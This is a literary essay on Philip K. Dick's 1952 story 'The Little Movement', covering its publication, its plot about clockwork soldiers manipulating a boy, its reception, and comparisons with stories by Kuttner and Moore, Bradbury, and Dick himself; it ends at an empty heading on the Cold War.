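# Philip K. Dick's "The Little Movement": toy soldiers that plot to rule through children

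## The story and its publication

"The Little Movement" is a short story by the American writer Philip K. Dick (1928–1982) about clockwork soldiers that pose as ordinary toys to take command of children and use them to defeat adults. The printed text is about 3,000 words long, fewer than the 3,700 sometimes given online. *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction* published it in November 1952, when Dick was twenty-three and had been selling fiction for a year. The novels that made his name, including *The Man in the High Castle* and *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?*, appeared in the 1960s.

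### Dick in 1952

Dick lived in Berkeley, California, and managed a record shop part time. When people asked what he did, he told them he was a writer. He later said that everybody in Berkeley wrote but nobody had ever sold anything, and that most people he knew thought it crass to send a story to a magazine. Science fiction had even lower standing. In a note in *The King of the Elves*, the first volume of a posthumous collected edition, Dick (2010) recalls carrying four copies of a pulp magazine into the shop, where a dismayed customer asked whether he read that kind of stuff and he had to admit that he also wrote it.

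Anthony Boucher, a mystery novelist and critic, did more than anyone to make Dick a professional writer. Boucher edited *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction* with J. Francis McComas and ran a small writing class in his Berkeley living room, where he read the students' stories aloud and explained how to fix them. Dick wrote "Roog", his first sale, for that class. After comments from McComas, he cut it from nineteen pages to nine, and the magazine accepted it on 15 November 1951. Dick said years later that without Boucher's help he would still have been in the record business.

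By 5 March 1952, Dick had sold five stories, including "The Little Movement," to three magazines. By July, when the Scott Meredith agency took him on, he had sold fifteen.

### Plot

In "The Little Movement," a man sits on a sidewalk selling small metal soldiers out of a box for fifty cents each. The soldiers hold him prisoner, make him wind them up, and choose the customers. One rejects two women and then picks a boy, Bobby, whose father buys the soldier.

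At home Bobby introduces the soldier to his older toys: a stuffed rabbit named Bonzo, a rubber pig named Fred and a straw-filled bear named Teddo. After he winds it, the soldier climbs a pile of blocks and locks the bedroom door. Before its spring runs down, it has Bobby lift it onto the bed, asks how many adults live in the house, tells him to keep it secret and orders him to call it My Lord.

On Tuesday, while Bobby is at school, a toy airplane flies in through the window with news from the factory, the unseen place that makes the soldiers and directs their plan. Adults got hold of most of the soldiers and have crushed many of them. Even those that reached children have been dying, and nobody knows why. Apart from My Lord, only three are left. The factory wants the second phase of the plan to begin, so that evening My Lord tells Bobby to go to a shop called Don's Toyland after school the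 next day and collect a package. The package contains two toy tanks, a machine gun, tools and spare parts.

In the morning Bobby sits for a long time with Teddo against his cheek, then puts the bear back in the closet and leaves. My Lord, alone, imagines capturing a second factory and building larger Lords. Then Teddo, Bonzo and Fred come out of the closet. As they close in on the dresser, My Lord understands what happened to the others and leaps. The toys hide the pieces under the carpet and consider what to do about the package. They have done this before, next door, with help from some panda bears, and Fred says he is starting to enjoy it.

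Dick never says where the soldiers' factory is or who founded it, and he doesn't make the soldiers aliens or robots from elsewhere, though some summaries describe them that way. The factory seems to be in poor shape, since the airplane reports that materials are running short and that some of the machines have broken down with nobody able to run them. The soldier picks the name "My Lord" for itself, after a moment's hesitation, and the narrator uses it from then on.

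### Acceptance and printing

The magazine accepted the story on 15 February 1952, according to its records, but Dick was still working on it a month later. With a letter of 19 March, reproduced on a fan page headed *The Little Movement*, he sent the editors a newly typed version with "a few minor changes only". He thought it much smoother than the old one, and added in brackets that he would have a stroke if it came back with a rejection slip. Since the story had already been accepted, he was probably joking, though perhaps a little nervously. Boucher had made him rework "Roog" thoroughly before taking it, and the February acceptance may also have come with requests for changes. The fan page dates the writing of the story to March 1952, which can be right only for the retyped version.

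Two weeks before that, on 5 March, Dick had written to Boucher about a different story, "He Who Waits", which the magazine later printed as "Expendable". He understood that the magazine would publish his first story there in August, and he had views on which one it should be. He thought "Roog" was a more ordinary choice than "He Who Waits" and "The Little Movement", which he called "more my own kind of story".

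Dick explained what he meant by his own kind of fantasy much later, in an interview with the writer Richard Lupoff. He said his early fantasies were psychological stories that started from the anxieties of animals or children and made the feared thing real. "The Little Movement" fits that description closely. A child might feel uneasy alone in a bedroom with a new toy that moves by itself, and in this story the toy does plan to use him.

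The magazine published nothing by Dick in August. "The Little Movement" appeared in the November issue, volume 3, number 7, which cost 35 cents and had 132 pages, according to Author Wars' *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction, November 1952*. The cover featured Ward Moore's "Bring the Jubilee", a long story set in an America where the South won the Civil War, but Dick's story was listed first in the contents.

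It was also the first story of his that the magazine printed, even though the editors had bought "Roog" three months earlier. "Roog" appeared in the issue dated February 1953. Magazines of the period often went on sale well before their cover dates, so those dates alone do not quite settle the order. Hollander (2011), in *Variations in the Canonical Text of Philip K. Dick's "Roog"*, found the copyright registration for the February issue, which gives the day of publication as 9 December 1952, still later than the November issue. "Expendable" followed in July 1953. Dick therefore got at least part of what he had asked for in March, since "Roog" did not go first, though his letter may not have been the reason.

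By cover date, "The Little Movement" was Dick's fourth published story, after three in other magazines. *Planet Stories* ran his first, "Beyond Lies the Wub", in July 1952. In September, it ran "The Gun" and *If* ran "The Skull".

*Stories (by date)*, the bibliography on the magazine's own website, contradicts part of this history by describing "The Little Movement" as Dick's first sale, bought in November 1951. Both details fit "Roog", which Dick called his first acceptance in a letter of 8 November 1951 to the editors who were buying it. The acceptance record for "The Little Movement" is from three months later. The compiler probably knew that the magazine was the first to buy a story from Dick and attached that fact to the first of his stories it printed.

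### The title

The soldiers call their campaign the Movement. The word appears once, near the end, when My Lord wonders whether the Movement will fail because its members are too tiny and too fragile. Here it means a political cause with a following, and My Lord uses other political language to match, calling adults "the ruling race" and children "a subject race" and describing a plan that advances in phases.

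"Movement" is also a watchmaker's term for the spring and gears that drive a clock's hands, so the title could refer to the mechanism inside each soldier. None of Dick's remarks quoted here mentions the title, so this second sense is an interpretation, but the plot supports it well. A soldier is helpless within the hour if nobody winds it. The street vendor once tried to escape by leaving the springs slack, and the airplane complains that adults just wait for a soldier to run down. The political movement therefore depends on the people it is meant to conquer to keep its soldiers wound. "Little" suits both meanings, since the mechanism fits inside a six-inch soldier and the political movement has four soldiers by Tuesday.

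### Reception and reprints

Dick thought unusually highly of the story. In October 1958, when Boucher was gathering material for a large anthology, Dick wrote to suggest some of his own work. He proposed "Foster, You're Dead", which he called about his best, and added "Beyond Lies the Wub" in a postscript. He also asked about the short fantasies that Boucher had printed years before. "If I live to be 100 I'll never write anything as good as those", he wrote. He singled out "The Little Movement", saying that when he read it he marvelled that he could have written it. Dick, then twenty-nine, attributed it to "the inspiration of youth".

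Boucher chose "The Father-Thing" instead of any of the three for *A Treasury of Great Science Fiction*, which Doubleday published in 1959. That story is also about a boy with a hostile impostor in the house.

The letter's praise should be discounted somewhat, because Dick was pitching to Boucher, the editor who had bought the stories, and praising them also complimented Boucher's taste. Only a few lines earlier, Dick had named a different story as about his best, although he seems to have judged his science fiction and fantasies separately, since he asked whether the anthology was to be strictly science fiction. His preference also changed later. In a 1976 note, which Dick reprints, he says that he loved writing short fantasies for Boucher in his early days and that his favourite among them is "Expendable".

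Even so, Dick's enthusiasm in 1958 was long-standing. He had already ranked "The Little Movement" above "Roog" in March 1952, before either was in print. He might also have looked back on it with regret. He told Lupoff that he gave up writing fantasy because people kept objecting that the things in it did not exist, and that his agent sent him very long letters saying the same. By 1958 he probably no longer felt free to write the kind of story he was praising.

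Andy Sawyer, a librarian and scholar of science fiction who reviewed *The King of the Elves* for Strange Horizons, counts "The Little Movement" among the book's minor stories. He describes it as "a Toy Story-like fable about infiltration through the nursery" and finds in it a "warped innocence" that it shares with Dick's better-known work. He is comparing it with "Roog", "Colony" and "The King of the Elves", and he admires the last of these because no single interpretation fully explains it. By the final page of "The Little Movement", by contrast, the toys are clearly alive and the plot against the adults is real, with nothing left to suggest that Bobby imagined it.

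A short, friendly review on the site Telltale Books, also headed *The Little Movement*, finds the story too short. The reviewer gets only a glimpse of an organised invasion and finds other parts barely developed. That description is fair, because everything the reader learns about the wider campaign comes from My Lord's thoughts and one conversation with the airplane, and neither of them knows why the plan is failing. Dick needed that ignorance for his ending, since a fuller account of the war would have given away who was winning. The reviewer also calls the theme common, but admits to thinking only of examples later than 1952. *Toy Story*, Sawyer's point of comparison, dates from 1995. The best-known older example is E. T. A. Hoffmann's "The Nutcracker and the Mouse King" of 1816, in which a girl's toys go to war at night and the adults refuse to believe it.

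The story's reprint record is similarly mixed. In 1955 the London publisher Rich & Cowan included it in *A Handful of Darkness*, Dick's first major collection, which also contained "Expendable" but not "Roog". "The Little Movement" did not appear in two later selections of his short fiction, *The Preserving Machine* (1969) and *The Best of Philip K. Dick* (1977), both of which included "Roog". It reappeared in 1982 in *The Eureka Years*, an anthology edited by Annette Pelz McComas, and in 1984 in *Robots, Androids and Mechanical Oddities*, a selection of Dick's stories about machines.

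"The Little Movement" has been easy to find since 1987, when it appeared in the first volume of *The Collected Stories of Philip K. Dick*. SF Encyclopedia's *Dick, Philip K* describes that five-volume set as still definitive. The story also appears in *Paycheck and Other Classic Stories* (2003) and *The King of the Elves* (2010), whose notes cover many of the other stories but not this one. More recently, Eric S. Rabkin and Jesse Willis devoted an episode of their podcast to the story, which Danielson posted as *Reading, Short And Deep #408*.

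## How the soldier tries to control the boy

My Lord, the toy soldier, is six inches tall and runs down within the hour, so it needs Bobby to do most of what it wants. It gets his help mainly by manipulating him through trickery or pressure. It never tries honest persuasion, which would mean giving Bobby real reasons and leaving the decision to him. The soldiers coerce the man who sells them, using force or threats.

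### Trickery and pressure

Philosophers have not settled on one definition of manipulation, but two of the theories described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) fit this story well. One treats manipulation as trickery. Robert Noggle wrote in 1996 that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them, for instance by planting a false belief. The other treats manipulation as pressure that is stronger than persuasion and weaker than coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King imagined a patient who isn't convinced he should take a drug but takes it because his doctor will be upset if he refuses. He could say no, but he finds it awkward to resist someone in the doctor's position.

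Each theory leaves out something that people call manipulative, since nagging deceives nobody and misdirection puts nobody under pressure. In 1978 Joel Rudinow combined the two ideas by defining manipulation as deception or playing on a supposed weakness. Critics object that such definitions don't explain what their two halves have in common. In *An Elusive Concept* (2025), a book chapter, the philosopher Shlomo Cohen reviews the main attempts and suspects that no definition will work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cohen's own view is that calling something manipulation means seeing one person as operating another like a mechanism. The image suits Dick's story, in which a clockwork toy tries to operate a boy like a machine but needs him to turn its key.

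Rudinow's version is good enough for reading the bedroom scenes, because My Lord both lies to the boy and pressures him, often in the same speech, and exploits a child's weakness, the habit of doing as he is told.

### The bedroom

The trickery starts on the sidewalk, where the soldier picks Bobby and the vendor protests ("Not the kid"). The soldier gets loose, walks up to the father's shoe, bumps into it, wheezes and stops. The vendor had just begun winding it, so it is probably pretending to have run down, although he was clumsy with the key and may not have turned it far. Bobby immediately shouts for someone to wind it up. His father, who has the money, thinks it is just a cheap toy.

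At home the soldier still pretends to be an ordinary toy. It says nothing when Bobby asks its name and lies still while he introduces the other toys. Once he has wound it, it pushes his building blocks into a heap, climbs up and turns the key in the bedroom door. Bobby asks why and gets no answer. Locking the door keeps the adults out of the conversation that follows, without a lie or a threat.

The soldier's first words to Bobby are an order to lift it up quickly. Bobby reaches down, the first sign that he will obey a voice simply because it gives orders. The soldier then uses force, gripping his hand so hard that he cries out, and tells him to be still. It did the same to the vendor on the sidewalk, digging its metal fingers into his hand until he gasped.

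After hurting Bobby, the soldier turns friendly. It compliments his room, asks whether he is afraid, and says with a laugh that it is only a little metal man. It promises not to hurt him and calls itself a good friend. The friendship is a lie, and the promise also puts pressure on Bobby, because his hand is sore and he knows the soldier could hurt him again. A little later it repeats the promise and says it is going to live with him, drawing out the words and watching him closely.

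Between the two promises, the soldier asks how many adults live in the house. Bobby hesitates, then names his father, his mother and his grandmother, whom he calls Foxie. The soldier also asks about visitors. It says three adults are not so much of a problem and starts to say what the factory thinks, but stops. This is a slip, because a friend would have no reason to see a boy's family as a problem, but Bobby doesn't question it.

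The soldier orders Bobby to keep it secret, telling him that the adults would not be interested. Claudia Mills, another philosopher in the encyclopedia's survey, describes manipulation as offering bad reasons disguised as good ones. The soldier's reason is a clear example, since adults would be very interested in a talking soldier that had locked itself in with their son. Secrecy also cuts Bobby off from the people most likely to tell him that he need not obey the soldier.

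Next the soldier tells Bobby it will be his private teacher and asks whether he will like that, then answers for him when he says nothing. This is partly a lie, since the lessons are meant to help defeat his family, but the soldier mostly uses the role to borrow a teacher's authority. Bobby already does what teachers say, much as the patient in Faden, Beauchamp and King's example gives way to a doctor. On Tuesday the soldier tells the airplane nearly the same thing, explaining that children have been taught to accept and that it is "another teacher, invading his life, giving him orders."

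The soldier first teaches Bobby to call it "My Lord." When it tells him to, Bobby leaps up with his hands to his face. The soldier repeats the title relentlessly, then says he needn't start yet because it is tired. Bobby never says "My Lord" in the story. Only the narrator starts using the name, so the soldier gets its title without the reader seeing Bobby give in.

At the end of the scene, the soldier's spring is nearly down, and it has to ask Bobby to wind it again in an hour. Until then it can't grip anyone, and Bobby could shut it in a drawer or take it to his mother. He nods and says "All right." By Tuesday My Lord is striding up and down the dresser, so somebody, presumably Bobby, has been winding it. His cooperation while the soldier is helpless is better evidence of its control than anything he does while it can move, though Dick doesn't say whether he acts from fear, politeness or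 habit.

My Lord keeps seeking Bobby's agreement, asking whether he will mind, whether he will like it, and whether he will do it. Most medical ethicists hold that manipulation makes consent invalid. By that standard, Bobby's "All right" would clearly not count, because he doesn't know what he is agreeing to and has reason to be afraid of refusing.

### The package

On Tuesday evening Bobby stares at his geography book. He gives up and goes to the closet for his old toys, but a voice from the dresser tells him he can play with them later, as a parent might when there is homework to do. He goes back to the table and puts his head on his arms while My Lord explains the errand.

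My Lord, the toy soldier, tells Bobby to go to Don's Toyland, not far from his school, and say to the man there, "I was told to come for the package." When Bobby says he has no money, My Lord replies that this was all arranged long in advance. Bobby asks what is in the package, and My Lord promises some tools and "some toys for you", nice modern ones to go along with the soldier. The package does contain toy tanks and a toy machine gun, but they are not meant for Bobby. When My Lord is alone, it thinks of them as weapons. Footsteps on the stairs cut the conversation short, and My Lord nervously wrings its hands and asks whether Bobby will do it.

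Some philosophers define manipulation as hidden influence, and the errand fits that definition only if the hidden part can be the purpose. My Lord gives its orders openly and calls this part of the plan extremely important, but it doesn't tell Bobby what the plan is. It also doesn't think it has convinced him. As Bobby goes downstairs the next morning, My Lord reflects that he won't want to do the errand but will. Noggle has more recently argued that manipulative pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgement. This may be happening to Bobby, but Dick doesn't describe the boy's thoughts here, only how tired and unhappy he looks.

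### The vendor

The soldiers coerce the vendor rather than manipulate him. He knows what they are and doesn't want them to have a child, but he sells a soldier anyway because they can hurt him. The philosopher Joseph Raz distinguished the two methods by saying that coercion interferes with a person's options while manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". The vendor's judgement is sound throughout, and he looks away as he counts out the father's change. The soldiers also use him to deceive other people, since his patter about an exciting playmate to keep the boy company is a lie told under duress.

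The toys work hard to hold their prisoner. Some of them must stay wound at all times to watch him, and he is the only person shown winding them. He has tried to escape many times, and My Lord still remembers with fright the day the prisoner left them unwound.

Bobby spends the day unguarded among adults he could tell about the soldier, then comes home to it in the evening. My Lord cannot check what he says at school. If manipulation works on Bobby, it takes far less effort than force, because he watches himself and also winds the soldier's mechanism.

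### Whether the plan makes sense

The soldiers reason that adults hold the power, but that nobody six inches high can control them for long. They think children are easier to use because children accept what they are told and can run errands that a toy soldier can't. If they are right, a soldier that reaches a child can bring weapons into a house without the adults noticing and attack the adults from inside.

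My Lord talks of ruling and subject races because, in its view, adults hold all the important positions and try to control every part of social life. Children have learned to accept this control because they can do nothing else. Adults are also too large to defeat by direct attack.

The story supports the claim about adults. The airplane reports that the largest group of soldiers fell into adult hands and that about half of the soldiers have been destroyed, stepped on by adults. (A dog reportedly broke up another.) The vendor keeps trying to get away, though he stayed under control long enough to put My Lord into Bobby's hands. The plan also needs an adult at Don's Toyland to hand over packages, so the Movement depends on adults even though it can't control them for long. Dick never explains whether the man in the shop is a prisoner, an accomplice or someone minding a parcel.

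The soldier's claim about children is less reliable. In the car on the way home, it recalls that children accept everything they hear and do what they are told, then adds, "Or so it was said at the factory." Bobby does what he is told without accepting everything he hears. He lifts the soldier, answers its questions and appears to keep its secret. But he also draws back from it, recoils from the title, raises the problem of the money and asks what he is being sent to fetch. His reluctant obedience is a weak basis for a conspiracy, because a child this miserable might stop winding the spring, or a parent might ask him what was wrong.

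My Lord seems to miss this danger because of its politics. It has decided that adults rule children, yet it never offers Bobby any freedom from them and instead becomes one more master, with a grander title than theirs.

The airplane's news that only three other soldiers are left should worry My Lord more than it does. The soldiers expected to lose many of those that ended up with adults, but they had counted on the ones that reached children to survive. My Lord is shocked, but it just speeds up the same plan. The reports don't show that children disobey, though, and it is Bobby's older toys that destroy My Lord. The plan made no allowance for them. The factory also withholds information from its soldiers, much as My Lord does from Bobby. The airplane admits that My Lord was not meant to know how few had survived.

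The errand is the most sensible part of the plan. Bobby goes to and from school without My Lord, the shop is close by, and nobody would be suspicious of a boy picking up a package from a toyshop. The story ends before we learn whether he collects the package, but his old toys seem to expect him to, since they are already discussing how to deal with the tanks and guns.

### Three other stories about children as the way in

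Henry Kuttner and C. L. Moore, a married couple who often collaborated, wrote about a threat that reaches a household through its children before Dick did. They published "Mimsy Were the Borogoves" in *Astounding Science Fiction* in February 1943 under the name Lewis Padgett, according to Strange Horizons. In the story, a man in the far future tests a time machine by putting a pile of his son's old toys in it. Scott Paradine, aged seven, finds the box of toys by a creek while skipping school and shares them with his two-year-old sister, Emma.

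The toys teach by rewarding and correcting play. A crystal cube holds tiny figures that obey Scott's thoughts and then set him harder problems. An abacus of oddly angled wires stings the children slightly when they slide a bead the wrong way. The children gradually learn to reason in a way that adults can't follow, and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Toys in SF* describes the result as a far-future education. Emma learns faster than Scott because she has less to unlearn. After about three months their parents hand the toys to a child psychologist, but by then the children can continue without the toys. They work out a formula hidden in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky", arrange pebbles and junk on the bedroom floor, and vanish.

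Nobody in "Mimsy" wants to conquer anything, and nobody gives the children an order. The narrator remarks that Scott would probably have lost interest had he realised that something was guiding his education. Scott also hides the toys without being asked and makes up a story that they were a gift from an uncle, whereas My Lord has to demand secrecy in its first conversation. The children's education continues to affect them after the toys are gone, but My Lord has to be there to repeat its instructions to keep its hold on Bobby.

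Ray Bradbury said he had learned from Kuttner. In an introduction dated July 1974, reproduced in Proza.ru's *The Best of Henry Kuttner* (2023), he doubted that he would have written "Zero Hour" if Kuttner's imagination had not led the way. The influence is easy to see, although the invaders use a different method. In Bradbury's "Zero Hour" (1947), aliens recruit children by inviting them to play. Seven-year-old Mink and her friends spend an afternoon playing a game called Invasion, building something out of kitchen tools and pipes on instructions from Drill, an unseen friend who talks to Mink from a rose bush.

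Drill, the alien in Ray Bradbury's "Zero Hour", makes better offers than the toy soldier My Lord. He promises the children no more baths, a ten o'clock bedtime, and two television shows on Saturdays instead of one. They will also run the world, and Mink thinks she might be queen. She can't wait to get back to work, while Dick's Bobby drags himself down the stairs. Mink's mother wonders idly how children ever forgive the "tall and silly dictators" who bring them up. Bradbury, like Dick, imagines children as a people under adult rule, and his aliens exploit this by promising them a revolution.

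Drill doesn't need secrecy either. Mink tells her mother almost everything over lunch, including Drill's view that an invader needs help from the enemy. Her mother laughs and supplies the term "fifth column". She has already lent the tools and, from the window, spelled a word for the girl taking notes. Interesting Literature's *A Summary and Analysis of Ray Bradbury’s ‘Zero Hour’* (2024) argues that the aliens succeed because turning the invasion into a game catches the parents off guard. They hear the plan and take it for make-believe. Drill recruits only the younger children and keeps out the older ones, who would laugh. Soon after five o'clock there are explosions in the yards, the invaders enter the house, and Mink leads them to the attic where her parents are hiding.

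Dick returned to dangerous toys in "War Game", published in *Galaxy* in December 1959. A bibliography page titled *War Game* records that his agency received the manuscript in October 1958 under the title "Diversion", which reveals more of the plot. According to Writing Atlas' *War Game*, inspectors on Earth are testing three toys from Ganymede, a moon of Jupiter. They become fixated on a set in which twelve toy soldiers attack a citadel. The citadel swallows the soldiers one by one, and the inspectors fear that it may be assembling itself into an atomic bomb. When it has absorbed the last soldier, it announces a victory and starts again. Meanwhile, the inspectors approve Syndrome, a board game that seems to them almost identical to Monopoly.

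In *War Game*, the toy soldiers that were the threat in 1952 are apparently a decoy. Joe Hauck, a sales manager, takes a game called Syndrome home to his children, listed in The World Dick Made's cast list as Lora and another boy called Bobby. He piles up stocks and thinks he has won, until the children explain that the winner is the player who ends up with nothing. The story implies that Earth's children will grow up thinking it clever to give away what they own, which would suit a rival world. The game teaches them this without speaking to them. They learn it by trying to win, so they have no order to resent and no secret to keep from their father. The rules puzzle Hauck, but his children like the game and he expects it to sell.

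## The toys that protect the boy in secret

### The last scene

My Lord is still on the dresser, thinking about tanks and guns, when something moves. Teddo the bear lumbers out of the closet and sends Bonzo, the rabbit, to the window, because he thinks "it came in that way". He presumably means the toy airplane. My Lord locked the bedroom door against the adults on its first day in the house, but it discussed everything in front of a box of toys. The old toys were in the closet on Tuesday when the airplane visited, so they probably heard its whole report on how badly the campaign was going. They must also have been listening that evening when My Lord gave Bobby his errand, because they know what is in the package.

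The toys knew about the soldiers even before that. Fred, the rubber pig, recalls a fight next door with "the first one we ever encountered", so they had met at least one soldier before Bobby's father bought him his. When Bobby introduced everyone and laid Teddo, the bear, on the bed beside the soldier, Teddo stared glassily at the ceiling but knew what was lying next to him. The soldier didn't know that Teddo was also pretending to be an ordinary toy.

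Teddo politely asks the "little Lord" to come down, since it has been up there much too long, and Fred thinks they will have to help it. Fred flattens his ears and leaps, while Teddo climbs the drawer handles "expertly". My Lord edges toward the wall and glances at the floor far below. It murmurs that this is what happened to the others, that an organisation has been waiting for them, and that everything is known, and then it leaps too.

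Dick doesn't describe the fall. In the next sentence the toys have already put the pieces under the carpet, so the reader has to work out what My Lord was trying to do. It probably wasn't attacking, since it had been backing away, and Teddo says afterwards that this part was easy and that the soldier next door was tougher. It may have been trying to escape, but Bonzo was at the window, Bobby had shut the door, and the other two toys would have chased it at once. A few minutes earlier it had worried that soldiers like itself were too tiny and too fragile, so it surely knew what a drop from a dresser could do. Suicide therefore seems slightly more likely than flight, and its last words sound like those of a spy who has been found out. But a panicked jump would look much the same, and Dick, who has reported My Lord's thoughts since the car ride home, doesn't report them here.

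My Lord calls its enemies an "organization", and it may be imagining something like its own factory. The toys mention only that they helped next door and that some panda bears came from across the way. That is three houses at most, and it sounds more like neighbours helping each other. Soldiers have also been dying in other children's rooms, so other toys are probably doing the same there, but Dick never says whether anyone directs the toys.

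None of the toys mentions Bobby in this scene. Although they can talk, they have let him go to school miserable, with an errand to run for the enemy. They discuss what to do about the weapons once he has brought them home, but not stopping him from collecting the package. Like My Lord, they don't tell him what the weapons are really for. He will come home to find the soldier gone and nobody to explain it, and he might stay afraid of the soldier for some time.

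Barlow, in *Reality, Religion, and Politics in the Fiction of Philip K. Dick*, treats the mask as one of Dick's most important devices and asks why anyone would wear a friendly mask except to hide an unfriendly face. That describes My Lord well. The old toys are harder to explain, because they hide from a boy they seem to be on good terms with. Dick doesn't give their reason, but perhaps they are following the old fairy-tale rule that toys come alive only when nobody is looking.

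### A dog and some spiders

The two other stories that Dick had sold to *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction* by March 1952 also have a protector, a being that fights a hidden enemy on behalf of people who don't know about it. In all three stories, the enemy is something that people see every day and think is harmless.

In "Roog" the protector is Boris, an ageing dog who belongs to Alf Cardossi and his wife. Boris sees the garbage men who come every Friday as Roogs, creatures with wobbling heads who call the garbage can an "offering urn" and eat the eggshells. The Roogs call dogs like him Guardians, and they consider the neighbourhood well cleared except for the little places around the Guardians. Before they leave, they look up at the bedroom window where the Cardossis are asleep. Boris can only bark "Roog!", which is the right word, but nobody in the house understands it. Alf is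 fond of Boris and wishes he knew what the dog was thinking. The neighbours complain about the barking, and Mrs. Cardossi hopes they won't have to give Boris away, which would leave the house without its only defender.

The hero of "Expendable" is an unnamed man who can understand insects. He hears two caterpillars by his mailbox preparing a report on him and crushes them. The ants then hold a council. An ant named Tirmus argues that the man is harmless because he has no way to pass on what he knows to other people. Another, Lala, answers that it is enough that he knows. The army votes to kill him. On his way home he walks into a spider's web and hears a thin voice telling him to wait and be careful. He tells the spider "Nuts to you" and goes inside, where ants cover the floor, but he remembers the warning in time to stop four steps from the lamp.

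The man drives the ants off with a garden hose. That evening a spider lowers itself onto his desk and explains that insects ran the Earth until men arrived from another planet and fought them for it. The war reduced both sides to barbarism, and the last people who remembered it bred the spiders to keep the insects down. As more ants gather under the floor, the spider cheerfully says it thinks the spiders can save him. He asks whether they are sure. A black widow explains, with some embarrassment, that they meant the human species and not him. Casual Debris' *Beyond Lies the Wub* (2025) finds the last line awkward. I agree, because the man apologises for having misunderstood, though his politeness at such a moment is also the joke.

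Dick saw "Expendable" as a story about the spiders. In his letter to Boucher of 5 March 1952, where he ranked "Roog" below the other two, he also suggested new titles for "Expendable". The fan page headed *Expendable* lists them as "Protection", "The Protectors" and "Protection Agency", the last of which he liked best. Any of the three would also have suited "The Little Movement". The title the magazine used emphasizes the man instead, and it was probably not Dick's. In May 1953, two months before the story appeared, he wrote to Boucher that the title puzzled him and asked what it meant and who had chosen it. He thought it belonged to another of his stories, about a shoe.

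In the letter, Dick grouped "Expendable" and "The Little Movement" as his own kind of story and left "Roog" out, saying only that he considered its type common. His later remark to Lupoff about making the fears of children and animals real would apply to all three stories. He may have set "Roog" apart because its protector is different. Boris is alone, frightened and losing, while the toys and the spiders work in teams, discuss their work and enjoy themselves. A spider tells the man that they "look forward to events like this", which is very close to what Fred and Bonzo say over the remains of My Lord.

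### What the protectors owe

Boris would tell the Cardossis everything if he could. *Roog*, another page on the same fan site, reproduces a 1978 note in which Dick says the story is about a good creature who can't convey his knowledge of a menace "to those he loves". The dog is loyal to two particular people, and his inability to warn them torments him.

The spiders can speak, and do, but they are loyal to mankind in general. They warn the man, keep him company and seem sorry about what will happen to him, but they don't change their plans. He had every reason to assume that they would protect him too. The ants attack him only because he knows about them, which suggests one argument for keeping people ignorant. Silence might likewise keep Bobby safe, but the argument is weaker in his case because My Lord has already told him a good deal and wants him alive and useful.

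The old toys fall somewhere between the dog and the spiders. They belong to Bobby, who has been sitting with Teddo against his cheek just before they attack, which suggests that they are doing it for him. But they also have a grievance, since My Lord has told him to leave them in the closet. They helped next door too, where the child was presumably not theirs. Their motive may be love for Bobby or just dislike of soldiers. Unlike the man in "Expendable", Bobby is rid of his enemy, but he never gets to ask his protectors how much he matters to them.

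### Whether the danger is real

A boy who thinks a toy is giving him orders, a dog who thinks the garbage men are monsters and a man who hears ants plotting could all be deluded, and Dick encouraged that reading. In a 1976 note on "Expendable", he says the story began when a fly buzzed past his head and he imagined it was laughing at him, adding "paranoia indeed!" According to Sawyer's review in Strange Horizons, Anne Dick, his wife from 1959 to 1964, thought the paranoia in "Roog" and "Colony", another early story, reflected his own state of mind. She might have been right about the man she knew, but he wrote both stories years before they married, and a writer's state of mind doesn't show whether the danger in a story is real.

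SF Encyclopedia's *Paranoia* makes a more useful distinction, between the few science fiction stories that are about paranoia and the very many whose attitude is paranoid. In the first kind a character imagines the conspiracy, while in the second it is real. Dick shows that he knew the difference in his note on "Colony", reprinted in *The King of the Elves*. He says that the ultimate paranoia is to believe that objects are plotting against you, and that he tried to invent a situation in which they were, without making any of the people deranged.

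"The Little Movement" works in the same way. The story begins with the vendor sweating over his box before Bobby comes along, and the narrator reports the soldier's private thoughts on the drive home. On Tuesday, My Lord and the airplane talk while Bobby is at school, and the airplane brings news he couldn't know. The final fight also takes place after he has left. Bobby likes to hold councils with his toys, so he could have made up a game with an unpleasant new toy as the tyrant and his old bear as the rescuer. But a reader would then have to suppose that the narrator is reporting the game as fact, and Dick gives no sign of that.

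Casual Debris says that the man in "Expendable" shows intense paranoia. He does behave that way, but the ants really are plotting against him. In a scene without him, they hold a council and vote to kill him. Fredric Brown's "Come and Go Mad" (1949) was a recent precedent, in which ants secretly control the Earth and drive mad the man who discovers it.

"Roog" is the doubtful case. Barlow argues that Boris may be wrong and can't know it. The first Roog in the story turns up at dawn, just before Alf asks about the newspaper, so Barlow takes it for the paperboy. He thinks that the next two, who sit on the fence and study a map, may also be boys, and he points out that the dog hears only part of their conversation. He concedes that the garbage men behave like no real ones, but he maintains that Dick gives no hint of any truth behind what Boris sees. Mckee (2011), in *Philip K. Dick*, takes the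 opposite view and says that the dog correctly sees aliens preparing an invasion while his owners remain complacent. Anthologists have tended to agree with Mckee. Linda Hall Library's *Philip K. Dick* describes Terry Carr's 1969 collection *The Others*, which opened with "Roog" and asked readers whether aliens were already watching and waiting to take over. Later editors put the story in books called *Invaders from Space* and *Invaders!*

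Dick's 1978 note supports both sides. He got the idea for "Roog" from a real dog named Snooper, who barked at the garbage men every Friday at about five in the morning. An anthologist turned the story down because garbage men do not have pencil-thin necks or eat people, and Dick replied that the dog was wrong and "a little crazy on the subject". But he then says that the Roogs knew this and enjoyed taunting him, which they could hardly do if they were ordinary garbage men. He ends by insisting that the dog was doing the right thing.

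The story gives Boris's view slight support. When the Roogs on the fence draw back, the narrator says that Boris can't hear the rest and doesn't report it. At the end, however, the narrator reports what the garbage men say as they walk away, while Boris is moaning by the porch steps, perhaps too far off to hear. Still, no human in the story sees a Roog. Barlow's doubt is reasonable for "Roog", but it doesn't apply to the other two stories, where the conspirators talk to one another with no human there to imagine them.

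### Infiltration and the Cold War

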